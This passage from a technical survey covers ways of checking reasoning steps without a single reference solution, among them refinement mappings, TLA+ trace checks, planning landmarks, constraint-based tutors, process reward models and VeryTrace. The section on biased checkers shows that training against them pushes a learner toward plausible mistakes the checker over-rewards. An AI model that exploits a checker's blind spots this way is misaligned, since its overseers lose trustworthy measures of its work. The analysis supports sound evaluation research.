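Rules about lists don't apply directly to a learner that records something else. Abadi and Lamport's solution is a *refinement mapping*, a function that turns each state of a detailed system into a state of a simpler specification. It must turn starting states into permitted starting states, and each step into either a permitted step or no change. If such a mapping exists, the simpler specification allows everything the detailed system visibly does.

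For example, the CLRS hints for bubble sort contain the current list and the two positions to compare next. If a mapping drops the positions, steps that only move them change nothing, and the rest are neighbour swaps. The same sorting rules can therefore check bubble sort, an insertion sort that works by neighbour swaps, and a person who follows no particular method.

Lamport and Merz use a clock to explain why a specification should allow steps that change nothing it describes. A clock that shows hours and minutes should satisfy a specification that describes only the hour display. Between two changes of the hour, that clock takes 59 steps that leave the hour unchanged. A supervisor who allows such steps has to limit them separately or apply the progress measure only to steps that change the list.

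Their main example has two programs that output the average of all the numbers received so far. One stores every number, and the other stores only how many there were and their sum. After receiving 3 and −2, the first program has stored both numbers, the second has stored a count of 2 and a sum of 1, and both output ½. A mapping from the first program to the second calculates the count and the sum from the stored numbers. (While a new number is waiting for its output, the mapping leaves it out, because the second program adds it only when it produces the output.)

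No mapping works in the other direction, since a count of 2 and a sum of 1 could also come from 0 and 1. Adding a *history variable*, which records past inputs without affecting what the program does, solves this. A *prophecy variable* predicts what the program will do, also without affecting it. In another of Lamport and Merz's examples, a program can cancel an input before using it. The prophecy variable predicts which inputs the program will cancel, and the mapping treats them as if they had never arrived.

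A supervisor with a finished solution could apply the same idea to detours by looking ahead. In 321, 231, 321, 312, 132, 123, the learner immediately undoes its first swap, so a mapping could turn 231 into 321. The mapped sequence is 321, 321, 321, 312, 132, 123, which passes even the strict progress measure apart from the two idle steps.

Abadi and Lamport proved that if one specification implements another, then under certain conditions a mapping exists, though the designer may have to add history and prophecy variables. The mapping can be hard to find. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to use the original kind of prophecy variable on a realistic example, so they introduced a simpler kind.

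### Checking traces of real programs

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to programs that run on several computers. Messages can arrive in a different order on every run, so one recorded run would make a poor reference. Traces are instead checked against a specification in TLA+, a formal language for describing which sequences of states a system permits.

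One of their examples is a protocol called two-phase commit. A manager may complete a transaction only after all the participants have reported that they are ready, but they can report in any order. The check has three stages:

1. Programmers add commands that log each event the specification describes, such as sending a message.
2. The program runs, and scripts merge the logs from the different computers.
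3. TLC, a program that explores the states a specification permits, searches for a permitted path that agrees with the log.

The log can leave out some variables, in which case TLC tries the values they might have had. Let $S$ be the set of behaviours that the specification permits and $T$ the set that agrees with the log. The trace passes if

$$S \cap T \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one behaviour is in both sets. With a complete log, $T$ has a single member, and this becomes the membership test from the sorting example.

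Programs and specifications can also divide the work into steps differently. An implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent, may combine two actions that the specification lists separately. TLC can accept this if the trace specification allows both actions in one step.

Cirstea and colleagues tried the method on several systems and found mismatches in all of them. In one version of two-phase commit, the manager counted "ready" messages without tracking who had sent them. If a participant got no reply and sent its message again, the manager counted it twice and could complete the transaction while another participant wasn't ready. The error was completing the transaction from that state, since the same step is valid from other states. Trace validation detected this error reliably.

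The method also helped Microsoft engineers reconstruct a specification for an existing system, the Confidential Consortium Framework. They wrote a draft from the source code and corrected it wherever it didn't fit real traces. When they checked the corrected specification, they found serious violations of its safety properties, and new tests confirmed that the program had the same faults.

Detailed logs make the search much easier. For a 90-entry trace of two-phase commit with 16 participants, TLC examined 91 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When the log contained only event names, one search strategy examined about 557,000 states and another didn't finish within an hour. A faulty run can also pass the check if the log is sparse. If no permitted path fits the whole log, TLC can produce the longest permitted path that matches the start of it, which shows the programmer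 roughly where the run went wrong.

### Extracting the shared parts of a reference

A supervisor who already has a reference can keep only the parts that every valid path must share. Research on automated planning provides a method for finding these shared parts. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the problem. In their example with toy blocks, block D sits on block C, and the goal includes putting C on A. Every plan has to clear the top of C, so "C is clear" is a landmark. Unlike a state property, a landmark doesn't have to hold all the time.

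The method first collects candidates by working backwards from the goal. For each fact it needs, it takes the earliest actions that could make that fact true and looks for conditions that all of them require. Those conditions become candidates in turn.

It then tests each candidate by removing every action that could make it true and checking whether the problem still has a solution. To keep the test fast, it uses a relaxed version of the problem in which facts stay true once they become true. Any plan for the original problem also works in the relaxed version. So if the relaxed problem has no solution without those actions, neither does the original, and the candidate must be a landmark.

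Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate the need for the test with a road map. A traveller can get from A to D through E, or by a longer route through B and C. The method works backwards and proposes E as a landmark because the shortest route uses it. It then removes all moves to E, finds that the traveller can still reach D, and discards E. Without this test, a supervisor whose recorded route went through E would penalise anyone who took the longer route.

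The same test can work on the reference path for 3, 2, 1, with the candidates taken from the recorded states:

| Fact in the reference | Can a valid path avoid it? | Landmark? |
|---|---|---|
| The list is 231 | Yes, by going through 312 | No |
| The 2 is in front | Yes, by going through 312 and 132 | No |
| The 3 is in the middle | No, it must cross the middle to reach the end | Yes |
| The 1 is in the middle | No, it must cross the middle to reach the front | Yes |

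The two paths share no complete intermediate list, but in both, the 3 and the 1 are each in the middle at some point. The reference puts the 3 there before the 1, and the other path does the reverse. Landmarks like these also depend on the permitted steps. If the 3 and the 1 can be exchanged directly, as in selection sort, neither has to pass through the middle.

Every fact that passes the removal test is a landmark, but the test can miss some landmarks. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is about as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution.

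The orders between landmarks need more caution. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025), which still uses these definitions, distinguishes facts that must hold at some earlier time from facts that must hold immediately before. Hoffmann and colleagues found no way to guarantee that all the orders their method produces are correct. They also use "reasonable" orders, which are meant to avoid wasted work. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, no solution obeys all of these orders. Their planner treats orders as suggestions, but a supervisor who deducted marks for breaking them could penalise correct work.

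Written mathematics is harder to treat this way because nobody has a complete list of the permitted steps. A person would have to judge which facts a solver could avoid, and sometimes few would be left to check. In the five-day version of the face-mask problem, the two solutions share only the final answer, 30, so there would be no intermediate result to check.

### Rules that apply only to some solutions

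Some errors are possible only with a particular method, so a rule against them has to leave other methods alone. Constraint-based tutors, a type of teaching software, do this by giving each rule two parts. Ohlsson and Mitrovic, in *Constraint-Based Knowledge Representation for Individualized Instruction*, write a constraint as

$$\langle C_r, C_s \rangle.$$

The relevance condition $C_r$ determines when the rule applies, and the satisfaction condition $C_s$ is what must then be true. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, if one disc lies on top of another, the upper disc must be smaller. The tutor finds all the constraints relevant to the student's work and then checks whether the work satisfies them.

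In the fraction problem from the first section, a constraint could require the denominator to be 5*k* if the student has written the numerator as 2*k*. This would catch a mistake in that method without affecting a student who calls the numerator *x*.

Ohlsson and Mitrovic's main example is SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries. It checks a query only after the student submits it, because the order in which the student types its parts doesn't matter. About 10% of its constraints are relevant to any one state. Some constraints concern only SQL grammar, while others compare the query with a stored ideal solution.

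That comparison is looser than reference matching. Suppose the ideal solution selects prices "between 10 and 20", and the student tests whether the price is at most 20. The relevant constraint then requires the student to also test that the price is at least 10. A student who includes both tests passes, even though the query looks different from the ideal one. Ohlsson and Mitrovic kept the ideal solutions because a tutor with an incomplete set of constraints would otherwise accept some wrong answers.

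The approach relies on the difference between knowing how to produce an answer and knowing how to judge one. Someone who says "left" and immediately corrects it to "right" evidently knows enough to spot the error, even though that knowledge didn't prevent it. This gives some reason to think people can write useful rules for tasks they can't reliably perform themselves.

Constraints can still favour one method. *Constraint-Based Modeling* (Ohlsson, 2015) describes a simulated student that learned subtraction by receiving a constraint whenever it made an error. It learned one of two standard methods, depending on which constraints the researchers supplied. In 52 − 17, regrouping takes ten from the 50, leaving 40. Augmentation adds ten to the 2 and compensates by subtracting 20 instead of 10. A rule that the 5 must always become a 4 would wrongly reject augmentation. A suitable relevance condition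 would limit the rule to students who are regrouping.

Ohlsson and Mitrovic also studied 100 randomly chosen constraints from SQL-Tutor and found that students broke each one less often as they had more chances to apply it. This suggests that the students were learning, but the study didn't compare them with students whose tutor matched their work against a single reference.

### People who judge each step

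When nobody can write suitable rules, people can judge the steps directly. Lightman and colleagues collected the step labels in PRM800K this way. Their labellers saw a problem, its answer and a solution written by a language model, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and reasonable, but it didn't have to resemble a step in a recorded solution, so labellers could accept unanticipated methods. People don't apply such a standard perfectly consistently, though, as the disagreements among Uesato and colleagues' graders show.

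The labels cover about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues stopped using labels after the first mistake in a solution. They also focused on labelling solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because the model must have rated at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment where a large reward model supplied the labels, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

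The reward model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Multiplying can lower the score of a solution split into finer steps, even though the step labels don't penalise this. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with 5 steps scores 0.90 and one with 20 steps scores 0.67.

All the labelled solutions came from one language model, so the reward model might have learned to give high scores only to solutions written the way that model writes them. Lightman and colleagues tested it on recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. It picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. So its step judgements also worked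 on somewhat different questions, but the test doesn't show how it scores a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method.

### VeryTrace

Software can combine written rules with judgement. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts a language model's reasoning into a small formal language and checks the result. First, a language model reads only the problem and extracts the initial facts, the assumptions and two kinds of constraints. Invariant constraints, such as "the robot never enters a blocked cell", must hold in every state, and goal constraints must hold at the end.

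Another call to a language model then translates the solution into formal steps. Keeping the two stages separate prevents the translator from dropping a constraint that the solution breaks. Each step is a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or the conclusion, and lists the earlier claims it depends on.

VeryTrace accepts a solution only if it passes all four checks:

- Structure: every step has the required parts and depends only on facts and claims already available, which rules out circular arguments.
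- Constraints: every state satisfies the invariant constraints, and the last one also satisfies the goal constraints.
- Steps: software repeats the calculations, and a language model judges the assumptions and deductions.
- Conclusion: a language model judges whether the final answer follows from the claims.

When a check fails, VeryTrace reports the step and the problem to the solver, which can revise its work up to five times. The design resembles the checks for 3, 2, 1 but lacks a progress measure, so a plan that goes in a circle before reaching its goal can pass.

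Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues tested VeryTrace on competition mathematics, planning a robot's route through a grid, and working out family relationships from short stories. The robot task is the most relevant to false penalties because many routes can be right, so a simulator ran each plan to see whether the robot reached its goal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking both solved the problems and did the checking. In Chain-of-Verification, the solver writes questions to check its own draft.

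| Test | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| Family relationships | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

VeryTrace's strongest result is in planning. On the mathematics test, it beat Chain-of-Verification by only one problem out of 30. With Llama 3.3 as the solver, planning success rose from 8.7% to 36.3%, but the stronger Qwen model still did the checking, and its feedback may have helped solve the problems. VeryTrace also uses many extra model calls, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from its rules and how much from the added computation.

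Better evidence for the mechanical checks comes from an experiment that replaced them with a language model's judgments of the constraints and calculations. Success fell from 82% to 77% on the largest robot grids and from 91% to 84% on medium ones, but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest. In the mathematics test, 81% of the checks on calculation steps ran mechanically, compared with 3% in the family test. The low share in the family test may explain why VeryTrace had no advantage over Chain-of-Verification there.

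On grade-school problems from ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. At those rates, about 16% of VeryTrace's rejections would be false for a solver that is right 60% of the time, and 53% for one that is right 90% of the time. Dropping the reference therefore doesn't remove false penalties when a language model has to translate the work and judge parts of it.

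### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq avoid those judgements by requiring the whole argument in a formal language. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the assumptions or earlier results by a permitted rule of logic. The truth of each statement is another inductive invariant. The proof starts from statements the user has accepted as true, and each permitted rule leads from true statements to true ones, so the conclusion must also be true.

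The checker needs no reference proof. In the fraction problem, a proof that solves for *x* and one that writes the numerator as 2*k* would both pass. A long proof full of detours gets as much credit as an elegant one if every step is valid. However, this method requires formalising everything, which Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues consider impractical for many problems in ordinary language. The formal statement also has to mean what its author intended.

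For research mathematics, this makes it possible to check methods that specialists haven't seen before. Lean can check a proof that rests on an entirely new construction, even though no earlier solution exists to serve as a reference trajectory.

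## Invariants that are too weak, too strict or wrong

Logicians have spent decades studying the rules that proof checkers apply, but most supervisors have to write their own and can make mistakes. A rule that is too weak passes faulty work, while one that is too strict penalizes valid work even though it doesn't compare that work with a reference trajectory.

### Four paths for 3, 2, 1

Suppose the learner may swap any two numbers, not only neighbours. The table shows how three possible rules treat two correct paths and two faulty ones.

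| Path | Correct? | Every list is a rearrangement of the input | Out-of-order pairs fall by exactly one | Rearrangement, and pairs fall by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321, 231, 213, 123 | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 321, 123 | Yes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 321, 231, 321, 231, … | No | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 321, 221, 212, 122 | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The rearrangement rule is too weak because a learner can swap the same pair forever without breaking it.

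Requiring each step to lower the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one is right for neighbour swaps. But in the list 321, exchanging the 3 and the 1 lowers the count from 3 to 0, so the rule rejects the fastest correct solution. Whoever wrote it was thinking of bubble sort, and it penalises selection sort much as comparison with a recorded bubble sort would. The rule still encodes a reference method, but one that is harder to notice. On its own, the rule is also too weak. It allows the learner to replace the 3 with a second 2, which lowers the count from 3 to 2, and go on to 122, which is in order but no longer contains the original numbers.

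The last column uses the looser progress measure suggested earlier for selection sort. It gives the right result for all four paths, but it can also accept a step that isn't an exchange. Going from 321 to 132 moves all three numbers, yet the step passes because the count falls from 3 to 1. The supervisor therefore still needs a rule about which steps are permitted.

A check can also be *vacuous*, meaning it can't fail on the work it is supposed to test. "If the list contains a 4, the 4 must end up last" holds for every path in the table, including the one that ends in 122. Constraints with a relevance condition are especially prone to this, because a mistake in that condition can keep the constraint from ever applying.

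### Evidence that only has to exist

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, give an example of a nearly vacuous check from software repair. Their system verifies workflows, which are written plans for a language-model agent. In the example, the agent has to explore the code, reproduce a bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit it. A language model writes conditions that should hold before and after each step, and the system checks them in three stages:

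1. Lean, the proof checker, tests the plan's structure, for example whether a step reads a value that no earlier step produces.
2. Lean tests whether each step's starting conditions follow from the end conditions of earlier steps. The agent hasn't run yet, so this stage assumes that each step can achieve its own end conditions.
3. After a run, Lean, ordinary programs and a language model test whether the end conditions actually held.

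The verification step had five end conditions, but four were markers for the second stage that nobody could test on a run. The fifth required only that the evidence of verification be non-empty text, so even "two tests are failing" would have satisfied it. GPT-5.2 had repaired the bug incorrectly and two tests were still failing, but the condition still passed in Lean because the model had written something.

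The third stage caught the mistake because it also compared the condition's purpose with the test results. The tool check marked the condition as false, and so did the language model, based on an error returned by one of the agent's own test commands. The system then rewrote the step's instructions to require validation against the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded. The proof checker did not help find the error. Detection relied mostly on the benchmark's tests, and many tasks have no such tests.

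Weak conditions can still expose a bad plan before anyone runs it. Wang and colleagues compared three plans that passed the second stage with three that failed, using five models on 50 hard repair problems. The passing plans solved 58.3% of the problems on average and the failing ones 43.5%. With only three plans in each group, one unusually good or bad plan could account for much of the gap. Fixing one of the failing plans gave more direct evidence. It had hidden earlier findings from later steps, and correcting this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 52% to 62%.

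The researchers also reviewed the 1,460 conditions the language model had written for 12 plans. They found 36 errors (2.5%), all of them conditions that were too weak. Correcting them didn't change which plans passed. Conditions that weren't counted as errors can still require little. In the repair plan that the paper prints in full, the evidence from every step only has to be non-empty.

A condition can also be too narrow, and Wang and colleagues warn that Lean and ordinary programs can then reject equivalent valid outputs.

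### Step checkers that approve plausible mistakes

A supervisor can train a model on step labels instead of writing rules, as Lightman and colleagues did, but the model can learn a standard that is too weak. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared several such models on PRMBench, which tests how well models judge individual reasoning steps.

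| Step checker | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B after PRISM training | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The first two checkers rarely flag correct steps but miss most mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, since a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. A checker that approved every step would be right about 73% of the time. GenPRM-7B has the opposite bias and flags nearly half of all correct steps.

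PRISM, their remedy, trains the checker on pairs of possible next steps after the same beginning, one correct and one wrong. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the two steps, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}.$$

The loss is small only when the correct step scores well above the wrong one, so a model can no longer achieve a low loss by approving every step. This change alone, with 12,000 pairs, reduced the share of wrong steps the model approved from 69.3% to 61.1%. The full method, which also adds harder pairs and orders the training by difficulty, reduced it to 47.1%.

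PRISM makes the harder pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as wrong because it comes too early. In the fraction problem, it could treat 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 as a wrong continuation of *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, although a student could correctly reach it by merging two lines. The training labels therefore depend again on the recorded solution's step size. The method raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to about 220,000, so most of the wrong steps are made this way.

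This may be one reason the share of correct steps that were flagged rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Some increase was likely anyway, since a stricter checker usually rejects more correct steps too.

### What such a checker rewards

Training against a biased checker pushes the learner towards whatever the checker scores highly. A common form of training balances the reward against staying close to the learner's original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of step $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, the best new probabilities satisfy

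$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the learner closer to its starting point. Suppose that a learner chooses an unusual but correct step 60% of the time and a familiar-looking mistake 40% of the time. If the checker gives them 0.4 and 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the mistake by $e^5$, or about 148. The learner ends up making the mistake 99% of the time.

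A supervisor who uses the checker only to choose among finished solutions faces a limit as well. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of wrong candidates that the checker passes. If it passes every correct candidate, the probability of choosing a correct one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of candidates grows. With $p = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, that is 49%, no matter how many solutions the learner writes. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the limit to 87%.

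Agrawal and colleagues prove this limit and argue that flagging correct work does less damage. A checker that rejects every wrong solution and half the correct ones will still find a correct solution if the learner writes enough candidates, provided every correct solution has some chance of passing. But if the checker always rejects one method, and the learner can solve a problem only by that method, more candidates don't help, and training will gradually remove the method. The theorem also counts any correct choice as a success, so it doesn't account for a loss of variety.

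When the PRISM-trained checker replaced the original checker as the reward for a small language model, the model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH problems. But its accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 5.0% to 4.0%.

### Searching for disagreements

If a supervisor writes the same rules in two different forms and one version accepts a path that the other rejects, at least one version is wrong. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build tests of whether agents follow a written manual. The tests check properties of the agent's sequence of tool calls. In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock, and any run that creates a purchase order breaks the manual's rules.

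The procedure has five stages:

1. A language model reads part of the manual and writes a scenario with checks, such as calls that the agent must make, must avoid or must put in a certain order.
2. Separately, it writes a formal model of the same part of the manual. For each tool, the model states when the agent may use it and what it changes.
3. Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, looks for a sequence that passes every check but uses a tool when the formal model forbids it. If there is one, the checks may be too weak or the model too strict.
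4. A language model decides which side is at fault and proposes a repair. Stages 3 and 4 repeat for up to five rounds.
5. Z3 then looks for checks that are too strict, and a language model decides whether to remove them.

For stage 5, let $W$ mean that a sequence obeys the formal model and $C_k$ that it passes check $k$. To test check $j$, Z3 looks for a sequence that satisfies

$$W \wedge \bigwedge_{k \neq j} C_k \wedge \neg C_j.$$

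Such a sequence obeys the model and passes every other check, so only check $j$ rejects it. In the sorting problem, a formal model that permits any exchange would show that "pairs fall by exactly one" is too strict, because Z3 could find the path 321, 123. But if neither the model nor the checks require progress, both accept a learner that swaps the same pair forever, and Z3 would find no disagreement.

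Using GPT-5.4, the procedure generated 703 tests in six domains, and 297 passed automatic validation. Anand and colleagues inspected these and kept 285, or 41% of the original total. The share kept ranged from 26% for a long manual on airline cabin safety, with 148 tools, to 71% for airline customer service. The discarded tests had faults such as checks that required an exact piece of text, which reintroduces reference matching. Unresolved tests can go to a human reviewer, but the team didn't review them for this collection.

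The inspection found no test in which the checks and the formal model shared a mistake. Shared mistakes are still the method's main risk, because one language model wrote both versions from the same text. A language model also decides which version to repair, and a bad decision could make both agree on the wrong rule. Z3 searched only sequences of up to 16 calls, so it would miss a conflict that needs a longer sequence.

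Anand and colleagues then ran six models on the tests and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, the agent had left out a required call or a call that an ordering rule depended on. A call with the wrong arguments counts as missing, so some of these failures could be false penalties if the checks were too strict about arguments.

### Testing on known work

A supervisor can measure a check's errors by running it on paths already known to be valid or faulty. The valid paths should differ in the ways described earlier, such as method, order, step size and notation. The faulty ones can be made by changing one thing in a valid path, such as removing a number or repeating a step. A check that passes every faulty path is probably vacuous.

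A rule's failures can also be used to repair it. The website Modeling Languages describes a method for database rules in which software generates weaker versions of a rule that wrongly forbids some sample data, or stronger versions of one that wrongly allows some. The designer then chooses among them.

The supervisor should report two error rates, because a single accuracy figure can hide a useless check. Let $f$ be the share of correct work that a check flags, $d$ the share of wrong work that it flags, and $c$, as before, the share of the learner's work that is correct. The share of flags that are false is

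$$\frac{cf}{cf + (1-c)d}.$$

The earlier formula for false penalties assumed $d = 1$. Suppose 90% of a learner's steps are correct. At the rates measured on PRMBench, 56% of the original Qwen checker's penalties would fall on correct steps, compared with 68% after PRISM training. The trained checker may still be the better choice, because it catches 53% of mistakes instead of 31%.

A check on a strong learner needs a very low false-flag rate $f$. If the learner is right 99% of the time and the check catches 90% of its errors, real errors outnumber false flags only when $f$ is below 0.9%. A small test can't establish a rate that low, even if it produces no false flags. After $n$ valid paths with none flagged, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level, so the supervisor would need about 330 independent valid paths, all unflagged, to show that $f$ is below 0.9%.

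A low overall rate of false flags can also hide a check that is wrong about one method. If 5% of correct solutions use selection sort and the check rejects all of them and no others, the overall rate is 5%, but the rate for selection sort is 100%. Testing each method separately would reveal this, but only for methods that somebody has thought of.

### Two tutors for one statistics problem

Research on computer tutors includes a rare side-by-side estimate of how much work it takes to write constraints. Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal built two tutors for the same statistics problem and described them in *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms* (2005). Students had to decide from a sample whether a population's average was above, below or equal to some value, such as a household income of $78,000.

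The first tutor checked the student's entries against 43 constraints. The second had 76 rules and used *model tracing*, which tries to reproduce the student's answer with rules for solving the problem, including "buggy" rules that imitate common mistakes. The table gives the development time in person-days.

| Work | Constraint tutor | Model-tracing tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the problem | 5 | 1 more |
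| Interface | 60 | 5 more |
| Checking engine | 60 | Used existing software |
| Writing constraints or rules | 18 | 120, including learning the software |

Kodaganallur and colleagues concluded that constraints take less work than model tracing but give poorer feedback. For example, students often divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when calculating a sample's standard deviation. A constraint that requires the correct value detects the error but not its cause. To give the same explanation as the model-tracing tutor, the researchers added a "buggy constraint" that matched the mistaken formula.

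They also found 12 constraints that seemed unnecessary because they prohibited combinations of entries that no likely reasoning would produce. They argued that a solution must have enough content for constraints to check. In their problem, the final answer is only whether to reject a hypothesis, so they made students enter the intermediate values too. One constraint required students to state their hypotheses before generating a sample. This rule deliberately prescribes part of the method, which the researchers considered necessary for teaching.

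They then tried SQL-Tutor, the database tutor described earlier. It accepted two wrong answers, one of which used "or" where the problem required "and", and rejected a correct query. The trial was short and informal, so these examples don't establish an error rate. Model tracing can also penalize an unexpected correct answer. If it can't reproduce the answer, the student gets an implicit signal that something is wrong, but no misleading explanation.

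In *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal*, Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2006) disputed many of these observations and conclusions. In *Implementing CBM*, Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2015) call the need for buggy constraints a misconception, because constraints are meant to represent correct knowledge. In their view, a designer doesn't have to collect students' mistakes or write a program that can solve the problem, so constraints also suit open-ended tasks. SQL-Tutor's constraints don't mention particular problems, and adding a new problem requires only its text and one correct solution. In *Fidelity and Efficiency of Knowledge Representations for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Ohlsson and Mitrovic also argue that constraints represent knowledge better than the rules used in model tracing.

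Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, in *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, rejected the critique and extended their criticism to constraint-based modelling in general.

The dispute over buggy constraints is partly about what a tutor is for. If a supervisor only has to check whether the standard deviation is right, an ordinary constraint is enough. A buggy constraint matters when the learner should also find out what went wrong.

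The development times don't establish which approach takes less work. One team built one tutor of each kind, and it built the constraint tutor first, so the second tutor could reuse the interface and the description of the problem. The 120 days also include time spent learning unfamiliar software. Leaving that time out, the team thought that a constraint and its matching rules took about equally long to write, but that the rules that plan a solution took extra work. The comparison didn't measure how well students learned or how often each tutor misjudged an answer.

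Writing the first set of constraints may be a small part of the job, since it took 18 of the constraint tutor's 143 days. Most of that time went into hints and error messages, which a supervisor who only needs a verdict could leave out. But the figure doesn't include years of finding gaps. SQL-Tutor had 400 constraints in its first study in 1998 and more than 700 by 2015. Some of the growth may come from covering more of the language, but Mitrovic and Ohlsson also say that the constraints have to recognise every correct way to write each part of a query. They found that constraints on a single state didn't catch all errors, so they needed some on sequences of events too.

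In a later paper in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Weitz, Kodaganallur and Rosenthal argue that the two kinds of tutor differ little in their underlying structure. They recommend that the same researchers build both kinds and that developers let others inspect their constraints and rules. Outsiders could then run both tutors on the same answers and count how many correct ones each rejects and how many faulty ones each accepts.
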